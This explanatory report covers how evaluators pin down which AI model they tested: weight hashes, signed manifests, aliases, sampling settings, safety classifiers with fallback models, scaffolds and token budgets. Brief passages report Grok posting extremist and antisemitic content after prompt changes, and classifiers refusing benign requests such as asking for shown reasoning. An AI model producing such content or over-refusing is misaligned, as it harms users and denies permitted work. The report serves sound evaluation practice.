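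4. It repeats the third step with each further block, starting from the numbers that the previous block produced. The eight numbers left at the end form the digest.

SHA-256 processes a file in blocks, and each block affects the starting point for the next, so a change anywhere in the file carries through to the final digest. In the usual text encoding, "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit, but their SHA-256 digests begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3 respectively. Nobody is known to have found two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so evaluators can treat a match as proof that two files are identical.

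Changing a single weight also gives a completely new digest, whether or not the change affects the model's answers. Suppose a developer stores a weight of 0.5 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. Flipping its last bit changes the weight to about 0.504, which would almost certainly make no noticeable difference in a model with billions of weights. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably ruin the model's answers. Nobody could tell from the digests which change was harmless.

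Measuring mass had failed to distinguish bosutinib from its isomer, but a hash picks up every difference, including those that don't matter.

### The same weights in different files

A model's weights are grouped into tensors, which are arrays of numbers, and developers usually spread a large model's tensors over many files. If one copy of a model consists of 10 files and another of 20, their file digests will not match, even if every weight is the same. Evaluators can get around this by hashing the tensors in a canonical order, meaning an agreed order that does not depend on how anyone divided the files:

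1. Sort the tensors by name.
2. For each tensor, write out its name, dimensions, number format and values, always with the bytes in the same order.
3. Compute one SHA-256 digest over the whole sequence.

The names and dimensions are necessary because the same six numbers could form two rows of three or three rows of two, and the model would compute something different with each. Some software renames tensors or joins several into one when converting a model for another program, which changes the digest. Converting 16-bit weights to 32 bits can also change it, even if every value stays the same, because the bytes are different. A published digest is therefore of little use unless the evaluator also explains how to compute it.

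A hash of the weights also leaves out the tokenizer and the chat template. The tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. The chat template combines the system prompt, the user's words and the model's earlier replies into one text, with markers that show where each part begins. If someone swapped the numbers of two common tokens, the model would receive garbled input even though its weights were intact. If the template lacked the marker that opens the model's turn, the model might continue the user's question instead of answering it. Evaluators should also hash the tokenizer and template files, which takes very little time because they are small.

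### Signed manifests

A digest can show that two files match, but it does not show who made them. An attacker who replaces a model on a download page could also replace the digest printed beside it. A digital signature helps because the signer computes it from the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data.

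*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, adopted in June 2025. The signer makes a manifest that lists every file in the model with its hash. These files can include the weights, configuration files, tokenizer and datasets. One signature covers the whole manifest. If someone alters the tokenizer, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and if they alter the manifest to hide this, the signature is no longer valid. The signature is in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.

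*model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for the project's software, describes three nested layers. The innermost is a statement that pairs each file's path with its digest. An envelope holds the statement and its signature, and an outer bundle adds the material needed to check them. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the software can hash files with SHA-256 or BLAKE2, either whole or in pieces. Because the statement lists files rather than tensors in a canonical order, dividing the same weights into different files requires a new statement.

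The value of a valid signature depends on whose key made it. The OpenSSF format accepts self-signed certificates, in which signers vouch for their own identity. It also works with Sigstore, a signing service that can link a signature to an online account, so the person checking it can specify the account they expect. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) leaves it to the recipient to decide whom to trust. An evaluator with access to the weights could sign a manifest of the files it tested. A regulator could then check years later whether an archived copy was the same. The signature would not show that the model was safe, or that a company's servers were running those files.

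Google (2025) envisions extending signatures to datasets and eventually to tamper-proof records about a model that both people and machines can read. Sharif proposes that providers sign every output, with a signature that ties it to the model version, training data and deployment configuration. This proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards, and it has not been adopted as a standard. If the provider holds the signing key, the signature mainly shows what the provider claims to have run.

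### Two names for one model, and one name for several

OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro separate snapshot labels, both dated 23 April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute, meaning extra computation done side by side while the model works on an answer. In *GPT-5.5 Pro*, OpenAI lists a price per token for Pro that is six times that of GPT-5.5.

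If OpenAI published hashes of the weights for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the two hashes would presumably match. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as a strong proxy for Pro's, but it tests Pro separately where it judges that Pro's setting could materially affect the risks. In those cases, a matching hash alone would be misleading, and the separate names would be more informative.

Anthropic names Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as separate models. If they had the same weights and differed only in their safeguards, a test of the weights alone would apply to both, but evaluators would have to test each served model separately. If the weights differed, no result would carry over automatically. Readers cannot tell from the names which is the case, so the developer has to tell them.

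One name can also cover several models. OpenAI defines Daybreak Blue as an alias for frontier general-purpose models with safeguards for defensive cybersecurity work. In August 2026 those models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could also request under its own name. Because the definition doesn't specify weights, OpenAI can replace them and keep the name.

A product that routes requests among models is harder to identify because more than one model may contribute to a single score. If an app sends 70 per cent of an evaluator's tasks to a small model that solves 40 per cent of them, and the rest to a large model that solves 80 per cent, the app scores 52 per cent, which is neither model's score. The router might use the large model more often on harder tasks, so the mix of models being tested would depend on the test. The result can still be a fair measure of the app, but to attribute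 it to a model the evaluator needs to know which one answered each task.

### Same bits, same origin or same behaviour

When people call two models the same, they can mean that the files are identical bit for bit, that the models come from the same developer or training run, or that they behave alike.

A quantized copy shows how these meanings differ. Quantization rounds a model's weights to a coarser scale to save memory. With 4 bits per weight instead of 16, a model with 100 billion weights shrinks from 200 gigabytes to about 50. The copy may behave almost identically to the original, but its weight files have new digests. If its maker publishes a procedure that gives the same result every time, a reader can repeat it on the original and compare digests. A match would establish the copy's origin. Evaluators have to test both models to find out how closely their behavior matches, preferably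 on the tasks that matter for their claim, since a small average difference could hide a larger one on long or difficult tasks.

Models with the same origin can also behave very differently, for example if someone trains a published model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

| Identifier | Who controls it | Same bits? | Same origin? | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | Provider | No | Usually the same company | No |
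| Alias | Provider | Only until the provider moves it | Usually the same company | No |
| Snapshot label | Provider | Weights only, if the provider keeps its word | Same released version | Roughly, as safeguards and software can change |
| Internal checkpoint label | Developer | Weights only, if its records are sound | Same point in a training run | Only with the same configuration |
| Repository commit | Repository owner | Yes, for every file in the repository | Same repository, though the uploader may not be the developer | Only with the same configuration |
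| Hash of the weights | Anyone with the files | Yes, for the weights | Same weights, but no proof of who made them | Only with the same configuration |
| Signed manifest | Holder of the signing key | Yes, for every listed file | Shows who vouched for the files | Only with the same configuration |

Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so two models behave the same when they have the same chance of giving each answer. Evaluators can only estimate these chances from repeated runs.

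## What is served along with the weights

Two copies of a model with the same hash can get different scores because the hash doesn't cover the instructions, settings and filters that a provider uses with the weights. These are part of the served model's composition. A different model may also answer some of the requests, which affects the served model's purity rather than its composition.

### Instructions the user does not see

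The model processes the system prompt and the user's question as one sequence of tokens, so a single sentence in the prompt can affect every token of the answer.

On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot xAI runs on the social network X, without authorisation. According to xAI's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok had repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts online.

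At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of its Grok bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt and led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* quotes xAI's statement that the update was "independent of the underlying language model".

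The timing supports xAI's account. Grok's behaviour changed within about a day of each update, and developers seldom retrain a large model that fast. But only xAI could inspect its systems, and a company may prefer to blame a line of text rather than the model it sells. The weights also mattered. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised by the toxic posts, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data. The same instruction might have had a milder effect on a different model.

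xAI was already publishing Grok's prompts when the July fault came in through other code. A published prompt may therefore differ from what the model receives, and the best record is the complete text after all the software has added its part. Someone testing an app from outside usually can't get this, and can only record the product, the date and any prompt the company has published.

A new prompt can also hide a problem that comes from the weights. On 15 July xAI described two faults in Grok 4 in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked what it thought, it looked up what xAI or its founder, Elon Musk, had said. xAI changed the prompts, but The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that the company was still working on a fix to the underlying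 model. Evaluators who tested Grok 4 before and after the prompt change could have got different results from the same checkpoint.

### Chat template and context length

A faulty chat template can lower a score without causing an error message. The International Network lists template mistakes among the ways a model can be degraded, and warns that such faults are hard to detect from overall results. The risk is greater when evaluators run the weights on their own computers, because they have to set up the template themselves. They should keep the template file and at least one example of the assembled input, so others can check whether the markers were in the right places.

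Context length is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including the system prompt, the question, any documents and the model's own earlier output. Claude Fable 5 has a context length of a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models. If another provider serves the same weights with a shorter limit, its software may reject a long task or cut off the beginning. An evaluator who checked the service only with short questions would miss the difference, because those would still work. The record needs to include the limits on input and output, and what the software removes when the text is too long.

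### Temperature and top-p

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Software turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, write as

P_i = exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T)

where *y_i* is the logit of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between the logits, and a high one flattens them. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0:

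| Temperature | Token A (logit 2) | Token B (logit 1) | Token C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Small differences add up over a long answer. If token C were a mistake and the model faced the same choice 20 times, its chance of never choosing C would be 73 per cent at a temperature of 0.5, 15 per cent at 1 and 2 per cent at 2.

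Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens. The software adds up probabilities, starting with the most likely token, until they reach a threshold. It then discards the remaining tokens and rescales those it kept. With a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, tokens A and B together reach 91 per cent, so token C is discarded and the other two rise to 73 and 27 per cent. At a temperature of 2, A and B reach only 81 per cent, so C is kept. The effect of top-p therefore depends on the temperature, and evaluators have to record both.

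Li and colleagues tested 12 open models at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9. They asked each question three times and covered six skills, including translation, summarising and following instructions. Scores varied far more with temperature in the smaller models. The largest relative variation in summarising scores was 154 per cent among models with 1 to 4 billion weights and 4 per cent among those with 40 to 80 billion. Translation scores varied by up to 192 per cent in the small models and 77 per cent in the large ones. Instruction following hardly changed up to a temperature of 1. It then dropped sharply, between 1.0 and 1.3 for small models and between 1.6 and 1.9 for large ones.

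These models date from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-3.5 graded some of the answers, so the numbers may not carry over to current systems. Renze, cited by Li and colleagues, had earlier found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had no significant effect. Temperature can still produce a misleading score in a weak model. On a two-choice test of word meaning, one model with about a billion weights scored 19.6 per cent at a temperature of 1, and 50 per cent, the same as guessing, when another program chose the temperature for each question. The change in temperature probably helped the model give readable answers, so the higher score is little evidence of whether it understood the words.

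Vals AI, another company that tests models, lists the temperature, top-p and top-k (a limit on the number of candidate tokens) for Claude Fable 5.1 as "Default" in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). It also lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens and the "max" effort level. "Default" is accurate, but like an alias, its meaning may be changed by the provider, so evaluators should give the actual values if they can find them. Some providers don't let customers set all these values. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek offered only partial control in March 2025. An evaluator may therefore be unable to use the same settings with two providers.

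### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort controls how much work a model does before it gives its final answer. A reasoning model first writes intermediate steps as tokens, which its later output can build on. At higher effort it writes more of these steps, and in a scaffold it may also take more turns. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 averaged 76, 91 and 103 turns per task at its three highest effort settings on the company's AA-Briefcase benchmark. The average time per task rose from 25.7 to 36.2 minutes.

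More effort often raises the score, but not always. Vals AI ran Opus 5 at all five effort settings on a set of programming tasks called Vibe Code Bench. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports scores of 76.7 per cent at "low", 82 at "medium", 89.8 at "high", 88.3 at "xhigh" and 88.4 at "max". The differences among the top three are small and may be chance. The score rose 13 points from "low" to "high", while Claude Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by only roughly 8 points on the same benchmark, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5*. Comparing one model at low effort with another at high effort could easily rank them in the wrong order.

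Each developer decides what its own setting names mean, so matching the names doesn't solve this. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5 at "medium" scored the same on its general index as Claude Opus 4.7 at "max", at a quarter of the cost. Evaluators should therefore record both the setting and the number of tokens the model used, which also depends on any budget they impose.

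### Numerical precision

Rounding the weights shifts the logits slightly. Suppose the two most likely tokens have logits of 2.00 and 1.98, and rounding lowers the first by 0.03. Software that always picks the most likely token will now pick the second, and the rest of the answer will continue from that token instead. Few choices are this close, but a long answer involves thousands of choices, so some may be.

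Li and colleagues ran most of their tests on weights rounded to 4 bits, then repeated them with three of the models at 16 bits. The best temperature hardly changed, but performance differed by 10 to 20 per cent. The largest of the three had 47 billion weights, so a much larger model might lose less performance from rounding.

Rounding to 8 bits is milder. Cai and colleagues trained programs to distinguish the writing of four open models from that of their 8-bit versions. With 10,000 training samples from each version, the programs were correct between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. In earlier work, similar programs were correct about 98 per cent of the time when comparing unrelated models. The 8-bit versions evidently wrote much like the originals, but this doesn't establish that they solved as many hard problems. Evaluators who run the weights themselves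 can record the precision, but those who use a provider often have to ask for it.

### Safeguards

Safeguards can be inside or outside the weights. Refusal training changes the weights, so it also changes their hash. A safety classifier is a separate filter that reads requests or answers and blocks those it flags. A provider can add, adjust or remove it without changing the weights.

Anthropic's system card (2026) calls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 "two configurations" of one new language model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5, unlike Mythos 5, includes safety classifiers that can decline certain requests. Anthropic released only Fable 5 to the public.

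A test with the classifiers off supports claims about theft of the weights or about customers with special access. It doesn't describe the public product, because the classifiers may block an ordinary user's first request. A test with the classifiers on is closer to that user's experience, but only as long as the classifiers stay the same. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch newsletter, calls such a score a moving target because Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time. Evaluators therefore have to record the date, whether the safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them.

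Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* notes that benign requests can also trigger classifiers in each area they cover, including cybersecurity, biology and the development of competing AI models. Another classifier blocks requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning in its answer. An evaluator who adds "show all your reasoning in a scratchpad" to a mathematics question might get a refusal because of that instruction.

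If the scoring software treats a refusal as a wrong answer, a model whose filter blocked the task gets the same zero as a model that can't do it. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for the Inspect software, warns that such a zero is indistinguishable from a genuine failure. Inspect has an option that reports an error when a model refuses, so that evaluators can count refusals separately.

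Looser filters may have given Gemini 4 Carbon its lead in biology on GDPx. Filters can differ even between models from the same company. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic considered Claude Opus 5 less dangerous in biology and chemistry than Fable 5, so questions in those fields did not trigger Opus 5's filter.

### Purity and fallback

When the model a customer named refuses a request, some providers answer with a different model, a practice called fallback. The purity of a result can then be defined as the share of responses that came from the named model.

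If a fraction *f* of tasks falls back, model A would solve a share *A* of them, and fallback model B a share *B*, the measured score is

S = (1 − f)A + fB

Suppose model A solves 60 per cent of tasks and model B solves 20 per cent, and the tasks that fall back from A to B are as hard as the others for both models. If 10 per cent of tasks fall back, the measured score is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 per cent, close to A's own score. But the filters target hazardous subjects. If 70 per cent of the hazardous tasks fall back, the score on those tasks is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32 per cent.

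Both figures can come from the same evaluation. In a set of 1,000 tasks, 100 of them hazardous, the filter might catch 70 hazardous tasks and 30 others. Overall purity is then 90 per cent, but purity on the hazardous tasks is only 30 per cent. A regulator who saw the 32 per cent reported under A's name would greatly underestimate what A's weights could do.

Real fallback rates vary just as widely. Anthropic put the average for Fable 5 at fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Artificial Analysis recorded fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, but on only 2 per cent of the office tasks in GDPval-AA (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

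Vals AI scored some runs both ways, first giving credit for the fallback model's answers and then treating each refused task as a failure:

| Model and benchmark | With fallback answers | Refused tasks as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with fallback and 94th without it, while its score on the broad Vals Index hardly changed. An average over many subjects can therefore hide a very large effect of fallback in the subject that matters for safety.

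For Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks at a computer's command line, Vals AI also reports that 23 of the 267 tasks involved fallback. The drop in the score corresponds to 16 tasks, so the fallback models helped to solve 16 of the 23. On the other 244 tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 86.5 per cent on its own. Of the three figures, this one comes closest to measuring Fable 5.1 alone, but it leaves out every task that the filter caught, and nobody knows how Fable 5.1 would have done on those.

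The missing tasks limit what a blended score can establish. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53 per cent, with 9 per cent of tasks falling back to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 solved all of those tasks and Fable 5 would have solved none, Fable 5's own score would be 44 per cent. In the opposite case, it would be 62 per cent. The true figure is probably much closer to 53, but the published numbers alone are not enough to determine it.

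### When fallback occurs

Anthropic uses fallback only when a safety classifier declines a request. If the named model is overloaded or its server fails, the customer gets an error. API customers must switch fallback on, and they can name up to three substitute models or let Anthropic choose one based on the subject of the refusal. Anthropic does not publish its choices for each model in advance, and they can change, so an evaluator who wants a repeatable result should name the substitute. Even then, the customer gets the original refusal if the substitute is overloaded, so the same script could score lower on a busy day.

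Results can also depend on which service the evaluator uses to reach the model. Anthropic's own apps switched automatically from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported, while the API returned a refusal by default. Inspect's fallback option works only with Anthropic's own API. On the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it only produces a warning, according to UK AISI. Two evaluators could run the same script on the same snapshot, one through Anthropic and one through Amazon, and get the two very different GPQA scores in the table.

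Two models can also work on the same task. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found that on several biology benchmarks, most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after it had begun the analysis. In the median case, it had already produced about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. The fallback model continues from the partial answer if the evaluator's program is set to receive text as it is written, but starts again without it if the program waits for the whole answer.

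Anthropic also records which conversations have fallen back to the substitute model. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation usually go straight to the substitute, so one flagged message early in a long task can send most of the work there. Anthropic recognises a conversation by a hash of its opening content. After one run of a task falls back, repeat runs within the hour might therefore also go straight to the substitute, and an evaluator could mistake them for independent runs of the named model.

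Because of such mixtures, evaluators have to state what they counted. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models produced about 4 per cent of the output tokens in its tests of Fable 5.1. Its earlier figure for Fable 5 was 8 per cent of tasks. A short refused question and a long programming job each count as one task, though the programming job may use a hundred times as many tokens. Comparing the two percentages therefore can't show whether purity improved.

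Results on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, show why the counts should be published with the scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a pass rate of 22.8 per cent for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6 per cent for those diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0 per cent overall. It also reports that about 35 per cent of tasks were refused. If that share had been diverted, the overall rate would be 21.0 per cent. A share of about 15 per cent would give 22.0, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

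To measure purity, an evaluator needs to know which model answered each request. Anthropic's API names the serving model in every response, and Inspect counts the fallbacks for each task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators who read only the answers would have missed it. Some substitutions may once have been harder to see. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy's website, reported that Anthropic reversed a policy of invisible safeguards on Fable 5 on 11 June 2026. That policy can't have covered every case, since Artificial Analysis was already counting fallbacks on 9 June.

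In its ranking of 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) included the fallback in the model's label, listing "Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 fallback)" at 60 points and Opus 4.8 itself at 56. Readers can see from the label that the score is a blend and which model to look up for comparison. For a safety decision, they would also need the fallback rate in each subject, because Opus 4.8 may answer very few questions overall but most of those in biology.

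## Tools, scaffolds and budgets

Two evaluators can test the same snapshot with the same settings, see no fallback, and still get very different scores because they use different scaffolds. In an agent evaluation, the scaffold is the program around the model that determines what input the model receives, what actions it can take and when it has to stop.

### What a scaffold does

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a practice server. A typical scaffold handles the task like this:

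1. It builds the prompt from its own instructions, the task and a description of each tool, such as a command line or a file editor.
2. It sends the prompt to the model and looks in the reply for a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and what to do with it. If the format is wrong, the scaffold may ask again or count the turn as wasted.
3. It runs the command in a container, a software environment separate from the rest of the computer, and adds the output to the conversation. It often cuts long output short.
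4. When the conversation gets close to the model's context length, it deletes the oldest messages or has the model summarise them.
5. It repeats these steps until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a limit on tokens, time, money or actions. Some scaffolds then start a fresh attempt.

A few words in the prompt can affect the scores. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, originally gave every model a prompt that only hinted that its replies would carry over to the next turn. GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with only a move, such as "ACTION1", and so left no notes for later turns. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced that ARC Prize had made the hint explicit. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already run, which would have cost an estimated $40,000. Their scores therefore came from a slightly different scaffold than later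 scores in the same ranking.

### What to pin

ARC Prize linked to the commit that changed its prompt, so anyone can see which words are new. A commit ID also identifies the exact rules for reading replies and retrying. For example, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* describes software that accepts moves as plain text or in a structured format and retries invalid structured replies. Software that counted those replies as failures would penalise models that make formatting mistakes.

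The list of tools needs to include their permissions, since a command line with administrator rights allows attacks that an ordinary account does not. Evaluators may not be able to see every tool a model uses. ARC Prize leaves extra tools off by default and declares any exception in a configuration file, but it acknowledges that a model may still use tools behind the provider's API.

A container starts from an image, a saved set of files that includes the operating system and installed programs. Evaluators should record the image's digest because a tag such as "latest", like an alias, can later point to a different image. The image fixes only the starting point if the agent can install more software. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents started from a basic Python environment and could add any packages from the internet. The researchers routed all traffic through a proxy that let them track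 and control it. A record of this traffic is useful because an agent that searches the web next month may find pages that don't exist today, including a solution to the task.

Limits should be reported with their units, including how tokens are counted. *Agent in a Bottle* gave each agent ten hours, one graphics processor and 5 million tokens. It counted an output token as twice an uncached input token, and a cached input token, which the provider has already processed and can reuse, as a tenth of an uncached one. If an uncached input token counts as one, an agent could use up the allowance with 2.5 million output tokens, or with 1 million output, 2 million uncached input and 10 million cached input tokens. *AgentXploit* (2026), a study of automated attacks on AI agents, adds input and output tokens together without weighting them. Two papers could therefore state the same token limit but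 allow very different amounts of work.

A stated limit may also differ from the one that applied. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, yet each of its twelve published runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games cost more than $17,000.

### One model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. As ARC Prize explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model uses *a*, the model's score for that level is

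(h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Reasoning doesn't count as an action.

In early September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published the model's results with two scaffolds, or harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for the semi-private set, 55 games that ARC Prize keeps off the internet but has to send to the provider's servers:

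| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

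The headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are the best results with each harness and come from different effort levels. When the effort level is the same, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at "max" to more than 80 at "low". Effort made a large difference to scores with the Standard harness and very little with the other. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may explain some oddities, such as a higher score at "none" than at "low".

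The harnesses differ in what information the model retains. With the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every provider, the model keeps only what it wrote in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and it uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

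OpenAI had described the effect of these two features in July, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move, using only its past moves and brief notes. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

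Forgetting lowers scores especially sharply on this benchmark because a model that has to rediscover a rule uses up actions, and the formula squares the loss. ARC Prize also stops an agent that has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since such a slow level would earn at most about 4 per cent. But levels come in a fixed order, so an agent stopped on the second level of a five-level game can't score on the last three, which carry 80 per cent of the weight. ARC Prize observes that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so an agent that starts slowly might still do well on later levels if allowed to continue.

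ARC Prize counted 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses. On these, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster, so the higher score did not come from more computation.

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every provider's model gets the same interface. Comparing two providers' adapters would partly mean comparing their memory systems. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human, and it also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface.

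OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9 per cent. It said in a footnote that it had used its own API harness, with two settings changed to match real-world use, and that the changes did not specifically target the benchmark. But its results table compared the 99.9 with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 for Claude Opus 5, both from the official harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the fair comparison with Sol is 62.7 against 7.8, and admitted that TNW's coverage had made the same mistake. The corrected comparison still shows a very large improvement. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI.

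The mixture has persisted. A results list that ARC Prize published in November puts GPT-6's score of 99.95 per cent, which matches the Provider Adapter score, in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.78 per cent.

### Scaffolds that work on one task and fail on the next

ARC Prize also ran a controlled test of specialised scaffolds before it released the benchmark. It hired researchers, who could see only three of the public games, to build general harnesses. It then tried the harnesses on the full public set and compared the same model's results with and without them. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0 per cent both ways.

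The first result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and play well if someone else supplied the strategy. The second shows that this strategy did not work in every game. An evaluator who tried only one game could have concluded that the harness was essential or useless, depending on which one they tried.

GLP requires measuring how much of the test item is in the vehicle. Similarly, an evaluator can check how much of its ability the model can use within the scaffold, for example by reading the assembled prompts to see whether the model still has the information it needs. It also helps to report the number of tokens the agent used, not just the cap, as *AgentXploit* does.

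Homogeneity also has a counterpart, which is whether a scaffold delivers the model's ability evenly across tasks. The harness that OpenAI criticised kept the whole history of a short game but lost the beginning of a long one, so the model had less to work with on the tasks that needed the most memory. An average over all the games would not reveal this. The comparison with GLP is only partial, because a chemist knows how much powder went into the flask, while nobody knows a model's full ability. An evaluator can find that one scaffold delivers more of that ability than another, but can't say what percentage either delivers.

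### What more tokens buy

A larger budget lets an agent try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested how this affects hacking ability. It compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, varying the amount of computation each could use. The tests took place on two cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. One required a 32-step attack on a company's network, and the other required a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computation allowed, with no observed plateau.

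AISI found much the same in its study of token budgets for cyber tasks. Each doubling of the tokens per attempt added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, which one can write as

S(T) ≈ a + b log₂ T

where *T* is the number of tokens and *b* is the gain from each doubling. Suppose *b* is 5 points. Raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, which is 4.3 doublings, would then add about 22 points. The last 5 of those points would cost 25 million tokens, as much as everything before them. The straight line can't continue forever because no success rate exceeds 100 per cent. AISI also cautions that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

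An online summary of this research, *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, reports that models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's harder tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. It gives an average cost of about 10 dollars a run. If those figures are right, a developer could easily afford the larger budget, and an evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have missed some successful attacks.

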